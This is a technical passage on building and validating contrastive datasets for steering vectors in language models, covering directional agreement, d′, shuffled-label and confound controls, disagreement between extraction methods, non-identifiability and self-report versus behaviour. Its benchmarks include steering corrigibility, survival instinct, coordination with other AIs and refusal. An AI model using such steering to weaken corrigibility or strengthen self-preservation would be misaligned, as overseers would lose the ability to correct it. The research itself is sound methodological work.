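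The same appendix also includes a result that the simple noise model can't explain. The behaviour ranked 34th had a similarity of 0.19 ± 0.65, a spread so wide that some samples must have given vectors pointing away from the reference. A few strong directions that change sign from pair to pair can cause this, unlike noise spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. The answer letter is an obvious candidate for such a direction. If it is the cause, balancing the letters will help more than adding pairs.

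### Directional agreement and d′

Two numbers, both computed from the recorded activations without running the model again, give an early warning of a poor dataset. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation difference of pair $i$ and $v$ the mean difference. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the two:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

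The other number is the discriminability index, $d'$, which Hundia and colleagues use to rank layers. If the activations' dot products with $v$ have averages $m_+$ and $m_-$ in the two groups and standard deviations $s_+$ and $s_-$, then

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

The toy dataset of capitals has a mean difference of (2, 1). This is what happens to both numbers when the builder pairs each capital with a city from the wrong country:

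| Pairing | Differences | Cosine similarity with (2, 1) | $A$ | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra–Sydney, Ankara–Istanbul, Ottawa–Toronto | (3, 1), (1, 0), (2, 2) | 0.99, 0.89, 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.1 |
| Canberra–Istanbul, Ankara–Toronto, Ottawa–Sydney | (5, −4), (−3, 7), (4, 0) | 0.42, 0.06, 0.89 | 0.46 | 3.1 |

Re-pairing leaves the mean difference and $d'$ unchanged, because both treat the two groups separately. Directional agreement falls by half, because the differences now also contain whatever distinguishes Australia from Turkey. Low directional agreement can therefore mean that the model represents the behaviour inconsistently or that the pairs are badly matched. For unpaired sets, where any pairing is arbitrary, $d'$ is the better choice.

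Directional agreement is inflated in small datasets because each difference is included in the average it is compared with. Even for pure noise, the agreement across $n$ pairs is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs, 0.20 for 25 and 0.06 for 250. Comparing each difference with the average of the *other* pairs removes this bias. In the toy dataset, this correction lowers the agreement from 0.94 to 0.89.

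There is decent evidence that both numbers are related to steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a workshop paper that preceded the thesis, sorted the 36 behaviours by how well they could be steered. With the plain CAA format and 250 pairs per behaviour, the results were:

| Behaviours | Directional agreement | Average gain for the intended answer, in logits | Inputs pushed the wrong way |
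|---|---|---|---|
| Six easiest to steer | 0.48 | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| All 36 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 33.2% |
| Six hardest to steer | 0.19 | Close to zero | About half |

The gain and the share for the hardest group are approximate. In the noise model, agreement is about $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, where $r$ is the length of the noise relative to the common vector. The noise is therefore about 1.8 times as long as the common vector for the easiest group, with an agreement of 0.48, and 5.2 times as long for the hardest, with an agreement of 0.19. The formula at the start gives about 30 pairs for the easiest group and 250 for the hardest to reach a similarity of 0.95 with the common vector.

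Across the 36 behaviours, Braun found that directional agreement and $d'$ each had a statistically significant rank correlation with three measures: how steeply the model's preference rose with steering strength, the average gain per input, and the share of inputs pushed the wrong way. The positive and negative activations formed two tight groups with no overlap along $v$ for willingness to accept correction, but overlapped widely for belief in average utilitarianism, the ethical view that average happiness is what matters.

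A third clue is the length of the mean difference compared with a typical pair difference. When pair differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their mean is much shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. Within each dataset, the individual differences varied fairly little in length, so Braun attributed unreliable steering to variation in their direction.

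These findings all come from one model and one style of question, and the correlations don't establish a cause. A high score is much less informative than a low one, because a confound that always accompanies the label raises both numbers. For example, contrasting instructions made the differences much more alike without clearly improving steering. With instructions, Braun and colleagues report an average gain of 0.91 and 29.2% of inputs pushed the wrong way, compared with 1.30 and 33.2% for the plain format. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours recorded in the same format, but not for choosing between formats.

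### Control tests

A dataset can pass both of those tests and still contain the wrong contrast, so the builder should also check whether something other than the behaviour could explain the result.

**Shuffled labels.** The builder swaps the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs, recomputes the vector, and repeats this a few hundred times. This shows how much apparent structure the method produces when the labels carry no information. With $r = 5$, the shuffled vector would be 72% as long as the real one for 25 pairs and 31% as long for 250 pairs.

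Shuffling the labels is especially important for trained classifiers, because a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each, including a random one. Braun fitted linear classifiers to 500 positive and 500 negative activations of this size, and they separated the groups with little or no overlap even for behaviours that were hard to steer. Only a classifier's accuracy on pairs it wasn't trained on counts as evidence. Shuffling can't reveal a confound, because it also breaks the link between the confound and the label.

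To look for confounds, the builder can train a second classifier on only the length of each text, or only its final token. If the true answer is longer in 70 of 100 pairs, picking the longer answer is right 70% of the time, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets. The same test works for anything the builder can measure. On the toy dataset, a classifier trained only on each city's population would get every pair right, because the capital is always the smaller city.

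If the surface classifier does well, the activation probe may be using the same surface feature. The builder can then balance that feature across the classes and check whether the probe still works. Training a classifier on the system prompts without the answers can also catch label leakage.

**Held-out topics and formats.** Pairs held out at random share every confound with the training pairs, so they only show whether the vector has fit noise. Holding out a whole topic or format is more informative. For example, a vector fit on capitals and painters can be tested on chemistry, and a vector fit on two-option questions can be tested on free text.

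Many vectors fail this test. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 new questions that resembled real user requests, half of them choices between two options and half open-ended. Vectors that worked on held-out questions from the original dataset made no obvious difference on the new ones in either Llama model. The judge's score multiplied a rating for the behaviour by one for coherence, so a loss of coherence could have hidden a small gain in the behaviour. Even then, the vector wouldn't be ready for use. Tan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that vectors had substantial limits, both on inputs like the training data and on altered ones.

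A second dataset, ideally written by another person from the definition of the behaviour alone, can be used to test the first vector. The tests are whether the vector separates the second dataset's activations and whether it steers the model on that dataset's questions. These are better tests than the cosine similarity between the two datasets' vectors, because a low similarity isn't necessarily a failure. Braun's seven prompt types gave vectors with similarities as low as 0.07 that steered about equally well.

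When the builder uses $d'$ for this, they should keep $m_+ - m_-$ without the absolute value. With the absolute value, a vector that scores the negative examples higher can get the same $d'$ as one that scores the positive examples higher. Suppose the second dataset consists of pairs like Paris and Lyon, where the true answer is the more famous city. If the first vector represents obscurity, it will give Lyon the higher score, and $d'$ may be as large as before.

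In re-extraction, the builder repeats the procedure with reworded questions and newly sampled completions, then compares both the directions and the effects of the old and new vectors. Without this test, the builder can mistake a chance result from one run for a property of the model.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used several related controls on Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built a mean difference vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and showing initiative, and had another model rate the steered replies on every behaviour from 1 to 4. They first checked whether each vector changed its own behaviour in the intended direction. Of the 67 vectors, 52 passed on the two Gemma models and 47 passed on Qwen, so between a fifth and a third of vectors made with the standard method failed this basic test.

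They then measured the effect of each working vector on the other 66 behaviours. A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 of them, depending on the model, and the median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come just from disturbing the model. The researchers also rebuilt the table of effects from two non-overlapping sets of test prompts, and the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. This is evidence that the measured effects are repeatable, but both versions used the same vectors, so it doesn't show whether new data would produce the same vectors.

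About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along one dimension, which ran roughly from terse replies to elaborate ones. A builder steering towards thoroughness or expertise should therefore check whether the vector mainly makes replies longer. Response length is worth controlling for, but it accounted for at most 19% of the effects Ong and colleagues measured. Cosine similarity between two vectors was also a poor guide to side effects, explaining at most 19% of the variation. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, steering towards the first behaviour raised the second, but steering towards the second lowered the first.

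An average improvement can hide a loss on inputs the model already gets right. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer. Adding the mean difference lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours they tested, by 7 to 53 points. The drop for corrigibility was 44 points, which is hard to reconcile with the method's 90% accuracy over all corrigibility questions unless the two tests used different steering strengths. The risk is still real, because the mean difference is the average step from a negative activation to a positive one, and adding it to an activation that is already positive may overshoot.

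### When extraction methods disagree

The mean difference, the first principal component and a trained classifier can give different directions for the same dataset. A property that varies a lot from text to text can dominate the first principal component even when the classifier gives it little weight. The mean difference includes that property only to the extent that the two groups differ on it on average.

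For example, suppose that true answers differ from false ones by (2, 2) on average, where the first coordinate is truth and the second is length. Suppose also that within each group, truth has a standard deviation of 1 and length has a standard deviation of 4, and that the differences between paired answers vary most in length.

| Method | Direction | What it mostly represents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (2, 2) | Truth and length equally |
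| First principal component | (0, 1) | Length |
| Classifier | (2, 0.125) | Truth |

The classifier here is a linear discriminant, which divides each average difference by the variance within the groups, giving 2/1 and 2/16. Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is 0.75. This disagreement points to a flaw in the dataset, where true answers are longer than false ones on average. After the builder matches the lengths, the mean difference becomes (2, 0) and points the same way as the classifier. The principal component may still be (0, 1), just as it still contained the answer letters after they were balanced.

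Im and Li compared these methods on a 7B Llama chat model, applying every vector to the residual stream at layer 13. The table gives the percentage of two-option questions on which the steered model chose the intended answer, for six of the seven behaviours.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | First principal component | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
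| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |

The mean difference also won on the seventh. Im and Li support this result with a theorem. Of all fixed vectors $v$ that could be added to the negative activations, the mean difference brings them closest to their positive partners, in the sense that it minimises

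$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert^2$$

The theorem is correct, but it shows only that the vector best matches the recorded activations, not that it is the best vector for changing what the model does. An average always minimises squared error, so the theorem holds just as well for a dataset in which every positive text ends in A.

The experiment also puts the other two methods at a disadvantage. Im and Li describe a principal component of the raw differences, which leaves out whatever all the differences have in common. If the differences were identical, this component wouldn't exist. The sign-flipping in Zou and colleagues' version avoids this problem, so the low scores in the second column don't necessarily apply to it. In the plot for corrigibility, the positive and negative activations were separated in a direction almost perpendicular to the component, as one would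 expect if the component had left out the shared direction.

The classifier's direction for corrigibility was similar to the mean difference, but its vector was much shorter. Im and Li tried multiples of up to 3, which may not have been enough, since Fan and colleagues needed roughly twenty times the strength for probe vectors on two of their models. On open-ended questions, the classifier did better than the mean difference for three of the seven behaviours, including corrigibility, where it changed the judge's rating by 7.6 points against 2.3. It also didn't worsen the answers to questions that the model already answered as intended. The mean difference is still the sensible default for steering because it needs no training and has the right scale, but these results don't justify ignoring a classifier that gives a different result.

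To compare the methods fairly, a builder should scale all three vectors to the same length, test each over a wide range of strengths, and compare their directions separately from their effects. If the classifier's direction differs from the mean difference, the builder should test the classifier on held-out pairs. If it fails on them, it has overfitted, but if it succeeds, the mean difference probably includes something noisy. The builder can often identify the source of the noise by reading the texts that score highest and lowest along each vector.

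### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The two halves of the dataset give different vectors | Too few pairs, or a strong property that changes sign between pairs | Balance the letters and other labels first, then add pairs |
| The halves agree, but directional agreement is low | Badly matched pairs, or a behaviour that the model represents in several ways | Match the pairs more closely, or split the behaviour into narrower ones |
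| Directional agreement is close to 1 | The same difference in wording in every pair | Write several versions of the wording |
| The halves agree, but the vector doesn't steer | A stable confound, or the wrong layer, position or strength | Try other layers, positions and strengths, then a second dataset |
| Shuffled labels do almost as well | Overfitting, or too much noise | Score held-out pairs and add data |
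| Length or the final token predicts the label | A surface confound | Balance that property and record the activations again |
| The vector works on held-out pairs but not on new topics or formats | A narrow dataset | Add topics and formats, and keep some of each for testing |
| A second dataset gets reversed scores | A confound that goes the other way there, such as fame | Combine the two datasets in equal parts |
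| The first principal component differs from the mean difference | Letters, subjects or lengths vary more than the behaviour | Ask each question in both orders and average the two differences |
| The classifier differs from the mean difference | A noisy property differs between the groups, or the classifier has overfitted | Check the classifier on held-out pairs, then match the property |
| Steering harms inputs that were already right | The vector overshoots | Lower the strength, or steer only when a probe finds the behaviour missing |

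## Whether the activations summarise the behaviour

Qiu and colleagues treat the activations at the last token of each demonstration as a summary of the model's positive and negative behaviours. For the dataset of capitals, this assumption could mean three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The activations predict the label | A probe can tell texts naming Canberra from texts naming Sydney | Accuracy on held-out pairs, topics and formats |
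| Adding the vector changes the output | The steered model names the right capital more often | A larger effect than random vectors of the same length have |
| The vector is the model's representation of the behaviour | The model relies on this direction whenever it answers truthfully | Truthful answers become rarer when a researcher removes the direction, and little else changes |

A vector that is the model's own representation should also predict the label and steer the model's behaviour. But a vector that does both may not be that representation, and a vector can do one without the other.

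People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a mean-difference vector from 756 pairs of prompts that presented an outcome as either open or settled. The vector also separated the two kinds of prompt in new material, including 40 pairs written by a different model. They then added or subtracted the vector while the model chose a bet of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median bet didn't change at any strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs in both directions.

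One explanation is that the distinction has little to do with how models bet. In a separate test without steering, language models' bets had not followed the human pattern. But the vector also had little effect when the model was asked directly to label each scenario as open or settled. The unsteered model was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing, and adding the vector raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. (Some of these prompts contained the instruction twice, so the figures are rough.) The activations held the distinction, but the model made little use of it even when asked about it directly.

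Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a mismatch in the other direction on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them, and used the difference as a steering vector. Nadaf also converted the unsteered activations at every layer into token probabilities, to see whether the right answer was already there. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector steered successfully although this method couldn't find the answer at any layer. In three others, the method found the answer but steering failed. A small non-linear probe found the answer in five of those first 10.

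Nadaf's vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32, so steering can work many layers before the model has reached an answer. This doesn't mean that a vector can steer when no probe can separate its two groups, because what Nadaf couldn't decode at the early layers was the answer to each question, not the dataset's label.

To get from a dataset to a claim about representation, a builder has to assume four things:

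1. The last token stores what matters about the behaviour.
2. One direction serves all cases.
3. The direction found is the one the model uses.
4. The direction keeps its meaning in new contexts.

SEA edits many directions at once, so it needs only a weaker form of the assumption that one direction captures the behaviour. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that biased answers may not be linearly separable from unbiased ones, so they also built a non-linear version of SEA.

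### What the last token stores

Causal attention gives the last token access to the whole text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation at that token, so the activation retains information about the whole prompt. The proof covers models with smooth components that start from random weights and train for any finite number of steps. Two prompts can collide only if the weights fall in a set that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting, and training doesn't move the weights into that set. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

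In principle, someone could recover a whole demonstration from its last activation, but the paper's recovery algorithm requires the activations at every position.

This is a very weak kind of storage, because the researchers counted two activations as different if they were more than a millionth of a unit apart. A checksum also differs from one file to the next, but it doesn't summarise the file. To summarise truthfulness, the activation would have to encode it in a form that is similar across questions and usable by later layers or tokens.

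Next-token training only weakly encourages a model to summarise the behaviour in its activations. A recurrent network has to compress the past into one vector, because it carries nothing else forward. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that a transformer has no inherent pressure to do this, because it can look back at every earlier position.

A complete summary is called a belief state, a vector from which one could generate every possible continuation with the right probability without seeing the text again. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) reports that ordinary forward training did not produce a compact belief state, but that adding a second, backward-reading encoder and an extra training objective did. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a different objective, which trains the model to predict its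 own next activation. Both additions suggest that standard training does not already produce belief states.

Some evidence suggests that activations instead hold information about the next token. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) compared the usual activations with a combination of the value vectors that attention passes between tokens. The activations were 15 to 20 percentage points better at predicting the next token, but the paper found that the combined value vectors captured the meaning of a sentence better.

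This is awkward for SEA because it takes activations from the end of a finished completion. After "It's Canberra." the model predicts that the reply is over, and that prediction doesn't depend on whether Canberra is correct.

However, the activations often contain information about truth anyway, as Li and colleagues' probes showed. A steering vector also doesn't need a complete summary of the behaviour, only a component that correlates with it. Some behaviours are more useful to store than others. A reply's language or tone affects nearly every later word, so storing it helps the model write the rest of the reply, while the truth of a finished answer may matter only if the user asks about it. Even for text the model is still writing, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found meaning spread over the generated tokens rather than held in a single activation.

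To test whether a demonstration's last token stores information about the behaviour, a builder could add a follow-up question such as "Was that answer correct?" and block attention from the new tokens to every demonstration token except the last. If the model still answers correctly, the last token contained the necessary information. Blocking attention can disrupt a model in other ways, so the builder should repeat the test with a different single token left visible.

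### One direction for every case

In 2024, Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how steering varied from one input to the next. They applied each steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded how strongly the model preferred the intended answer at each. They defined an input's steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to these points. A negative slope means the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer.

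In several of the 40 datasets, nearly half of the inputs had negative slopes. Some datasets had two separate clusters of slopes, occasionally with one on each side of zero. You can't see this from the average slope. If 60% of inputs have a slope of 2 and the rest have a slope of −1, the average is still positive, at 0.8.

Tan and colleagues offered several explanations. The datasets might be too small or too low in quality, the model might not represent the behaviour linearly, or one name might cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were usually easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 too (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the cause lies in the datasets or in something that two quite different models share.

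Braun later linked the reversals to pair differences that point in different directions, and concluded that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents non-linearly. The measurements fit that conclusion, but two linear behaviours grouped under one name would produce the same pattern. To distinguish between these explanations, a builder can sort the questions by subject or wording and compute a vector for each group. If each vector steers its own group reliably, the label was too broad. *IDEEA* addresses the same problem in practice by using clusters to add different vectors for different inputs.

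Successful steering at modest strengths is also weaker evidence for linearity than it seems because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a curved function is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The linear representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that a concept has one direction everywhere in the activation space.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives counterexamples to two parts of that claim. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model for a different task, and only that task, at each of four strengths, so a longer vector need not mean more of the same concept. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but whose sum steered for an unrelated one, so adding two vectors need not combine their concepts.

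This sounds almost paradoxical, but it needs nothing exotic. Suppose that later layers contain three features, each of which responds only when its input is between 0.6 and 1.4. (A few MLP units can create such a response by cancelling one another outside the range.) Take two vectors, $u$ and $w$:

| Vector added | Input to feature A | Input to feature B | Input to feature C | Feature that responds |
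|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | B |
| $u$ | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | A |
| $2u$ | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | C |
| $w$ | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | B |
| $u + w$ | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | C |

Although the inputs are linear in the vector, the responses are nonlinear, which is enough for one direction to have three effects and for a sum of two vectors to have an effect that neither has alone.

It is unclear how much this matters for contrastive datasets, because Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, not by averaging over pairs. Gradient descent can produce any vector that meets the training objective, however peculiar. *Power steering: behavior steering via layer to layer Jacobian*, a post about a related method, notes that such a search can exploit non-linearities and find directions away from the activations a model normally produces. A mean difference is computed from the data before anyone tests its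 effect, so it is unlikely to steer for four unrelated tasks at four strengths by chance.

Hewitt anticipates this objection and rejects it, arguing that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that trained vectors steer better with less damage to quality. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks mean differences are more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

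That demand is fair, but the two kinds of vector still seem to differ in a way that matters. The experiments refute the general rule that a direction has the same meaning at every strength. They don't show how often mean differences break that rule, and Hewitt grants that some directions may be linear. Trained vectors steer better, and if they are also less natural, steering success can't be much evidence that a vector is natural.

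One workable definition would be that the steered activation stays within the range that ordinary text produces. In the toy dataset with Canberra, Ankara and Ottawa, the positive activations have dot products of 8 to 13 with the mean difference of (2, 1). A strength that pushes an activation's dot product to 40 moves it into a region where the dataset has no examples. Leaving the range is a clear warning that the activation is unusual, though an activation within the range along this direction can still be unusual in other ways.

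The matching experiment requires few resources. The builder steers the model with the mean difference at a wide range of strengths and scores several unrelated behaviours at each. The builder then steers with the sum of two mean differences and checks whether both target behaviours appear.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if one direction works everywhere, it may not be the one the model uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering cannot show which direction the model uses, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

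Their proof uses the Jacobian $J(x)$, a matrix that shows how much each output logit changes when each number in the activation changes slightly, for a prompt $x$. For small steps, adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the logits by about $\alpha J(x)v$. If there is a vector $v_0$ with $J(x)v_0 = 0$, then

$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)v$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect, as does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$. If the logits depended only on the first of two numbers, the mean difference (2, 1) would steer exactly like (2, 0) or (2, −7).

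The proposition assumes that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the behaviour, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output. These conditions don't guarantee that $v_0$ exists. The Jacobian must also have a rank lower than the number of activation dimensions, and a model usually has far more logits than activation dimensions, so its Jacobian could have full rank. The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt, so the same $v_0$ would have to have no effect on the output for any of them. The argument does make an approximate version of the proposition plausible, in which many directions have little effect on most prompts.

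Venkatesh and Kurapath support the idea of a large null space (the set of directions with no effect) by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found noticeable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions. But this doesn't show which directions have no effect on the later layers, and they acknowledge that they didn't check whether those are the directions with little variation. The sample size also limits the count, because 200 prompts with one activation each can't reveal more than 200 directions.

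The main experiment compared outputs steered by $v$ with outputs steered by $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector. The measure was Cohen's $d$, which has the same form as $d'$ but compares the two sets of outputs, so it should be close to zero if the vectors are equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.12 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 on Qwen2.5-3B. Values below 0.2 count as negligible. However, the random vectors had length 1, so adding them barely changed the mean difference if it was much longer than that, as raw mean differences often are.

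The mean difference and the first principal component also had similar effects, with $d$ below 0.27 for every trait, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. In a further test on different kinds of prompt, $d$ rose to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifier's scores. But $d$ divides by the spread of the scores, so more variance should have made it smaller.

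The strongest evidence against exact equivalence is in their appendix, where they added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$ and compared the logits directly. On Qwen, adding this vector moved the logits 85% to 105% as much as the original steering with $v$ had. On Llama, it moved them 54% to 84% as much. A vector in the null space would not move the logits at all.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing $v$ with an unrelated random vector moved the logits even further. We would expect this from geometry alone, because adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as $v$ moves the activation by that length, while replacing $v$ with that vector moves it $\sqrt{2}$ times as far. If the model responded equally to every direction, the ratio of the effect of adding to the effect of replacing would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. On Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

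The perpendicular vectors changed the output, but mostly in ways that a classifier for formality or sentiment doesn't detect. This still supports a modest form of non-identifiability, since a behaviour score can't identify a unique vector. Other studies also support this. Braun's seven prompt types produced very different vectors with similar effects, and Nadaf cites work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

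A builder has more to go on than the output, however. The dataset contains activations, and $v$ and $v + v_0$ differ there even if the model's answers don't. Several kinds of data would narrow the set of candidates:

- **More varied prompts.** A direction that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another. If each prompt responded to 60 directions that no other prompt responded to, 69 prompts would cover all 4,096 dimensions. Real prompts overlap, so a builder would need more.
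- **Pairs that change one concept at a time.** *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that a method may recover concepts only as a linear mixture, so that the vector for truth also shifts fame or length. Undoing the mixture takes pairs for every concept in which that concept alone changes.
- **Pairs that change a few concepts each.** Single-concept pairs are hard to write. The same paper's alternative is to let pairs change several concepts and have the method explain each one with as few changes as possible, which can separate the concepts without labels for them.
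- **Several environments.** Research on causal representations has proved that data from different settings can isolate a causal factor under certain assumptions. Venkatesh and Kurapath mention this work but didn't test whether it helps with steering vectors.

Another check compares a steering vector with directions found without the contrast pairs. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla did this for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector represents its concept, breaking it down into the directions of a sparse autoencoder should recover the direction for that concept. The correct direction was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because its directions are themselves estimates and may have the wrong labels.

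Removing the direction is a more direct test than either. The builder projects it out of the activations while the unsteered model answers ordinary questions, and does the same with random directions for comparison. If the model is still as likely to answer "Canberra", it either doesn't rely on the direction or can produce the answer another way.

### New prompts and new tasks

Vectors for simple tasks transfer well between prompts. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?", then extracted a vector with one template and tested it on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points on the tasks that were easiest to steer. The largest drop, 17.6 points, was on translating English words into Spanish.

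Behaviours such as corrigibility are harder. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts in which the system message or the user told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. They measured transfer by dividing the vector's steerability in the new setting by the steerability of a vector extracted in that setting. If the transferred vector has a steerability slope of 0.6 and the other vector 0.8, the ratio is 0.75.

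Vectors that worked in the original setting generally also worked in the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. But steering was weaker on average in the new settings, and for several behaviours it failed after fairly ordinary changes to the prompt. Transfer also tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, though this correlation was weak for Llama 2 (−0.26) and moderate for Qwen 1.5 (−0.46). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people usually steer a model to make it do something it normally doesn't.

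Including several system prompts and formats makes the dataset broader, but this helps only if the behaviour has a common direction across them. Otherwise, the average will mix several directions and may match none of them. It is better to compute a vector for each format and test it on the others before pooling the data.

### What a model says about itself and what it does

A dataset might show a model describing itself as cautious or acting cautiously. These are different contexts, but a builder can easily miss the difference because the word "behaviour" covers both.

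In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling games that psychologists use with people. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over before stopping. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality in general and one about risky activities.

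They built steering vectors with nine methods from four families. For most methods, the vector was a mean difference at the last token of the prompt. They added and subtracted each vector, took the difference between the two results, and divided it by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. They counted only effects larger than 3.5 of these standard deviations.

| Where the contrast came from | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
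|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take or avoid risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Descriptions of people had a real effect in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of the 40 game tests. The model's own choices had an effect in all 16 game tests but very little effect on the questionnaires. Higher strengths didn't change this pattern.

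Only the instructions affected both, and most of their effect on behaviour came from a confound. The instruction "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible" contrasts large numbers with small ones as well as risk with caution. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve vectors for surface features such as quantity, wording and answer format, and removed those components from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, compared with 74% for the vectors from the model's own choices. The remaining effect of the instruction vectors did not exceed the threshold at any strength.

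The directions for self-report and behaviour were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers removed from a vector everything it shared with the other group's directions, it kept 92% to 102% of its effect. Vectors within the same group depended more on one another. Their effects fell to between 32% and 61% when the researchers removed the directions of another family in that group from the model's activations. Some of that loss may come from disrupting the model's ability to answer at all.

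Blending a self-report vector with a behaviour vector moved self-report and behaviour together in 91% of cases. Reversing the sign of the self-report vector made the model claim to take more risk while taking less, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Adding two vectors did combine their effects here, which bears on Hewitt's note. One of the self-report vectors was a sum of five, one for each trait in the personality profile. The behaviour vectors came from contrasts in the model's own choices, so vectors from contrastive data can compose, even though training can find exceptions.

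The behaviour vectors may not represent a willingness to take risks. The researchers sorted the boards in the card game into two groups by how many cards the model would turn over, then contrasted the groups. The boards on which a model turns over many cards presumably offer better odds, so the vectors may represent how favourable the board is instead. They kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, which fits this reading. If so, the study shows less about the gap between what models say and what they do than about how differently two datasets can define the same behaviour, which is just as much of a problem for someone building a dataset.

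Training a model on choices can change its self-reports even where a vector extracted from choices doesn't. According to *Interim research report: mechanisms of awareness*, fine-tuning a model on 288 multiple-choice questions with risky answers led it to describe itself as a risk-taker, although the training data contained no examples of self-description.

Single decisions in two games, made by fairly small models, are weak evidence of how an agent that works for hours would behave. But the same check is easy to run on other behaviours. For honesty, a builder would measure how often the steered model still answers "Canberra" when the user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, and separately ask the model how honest it is.
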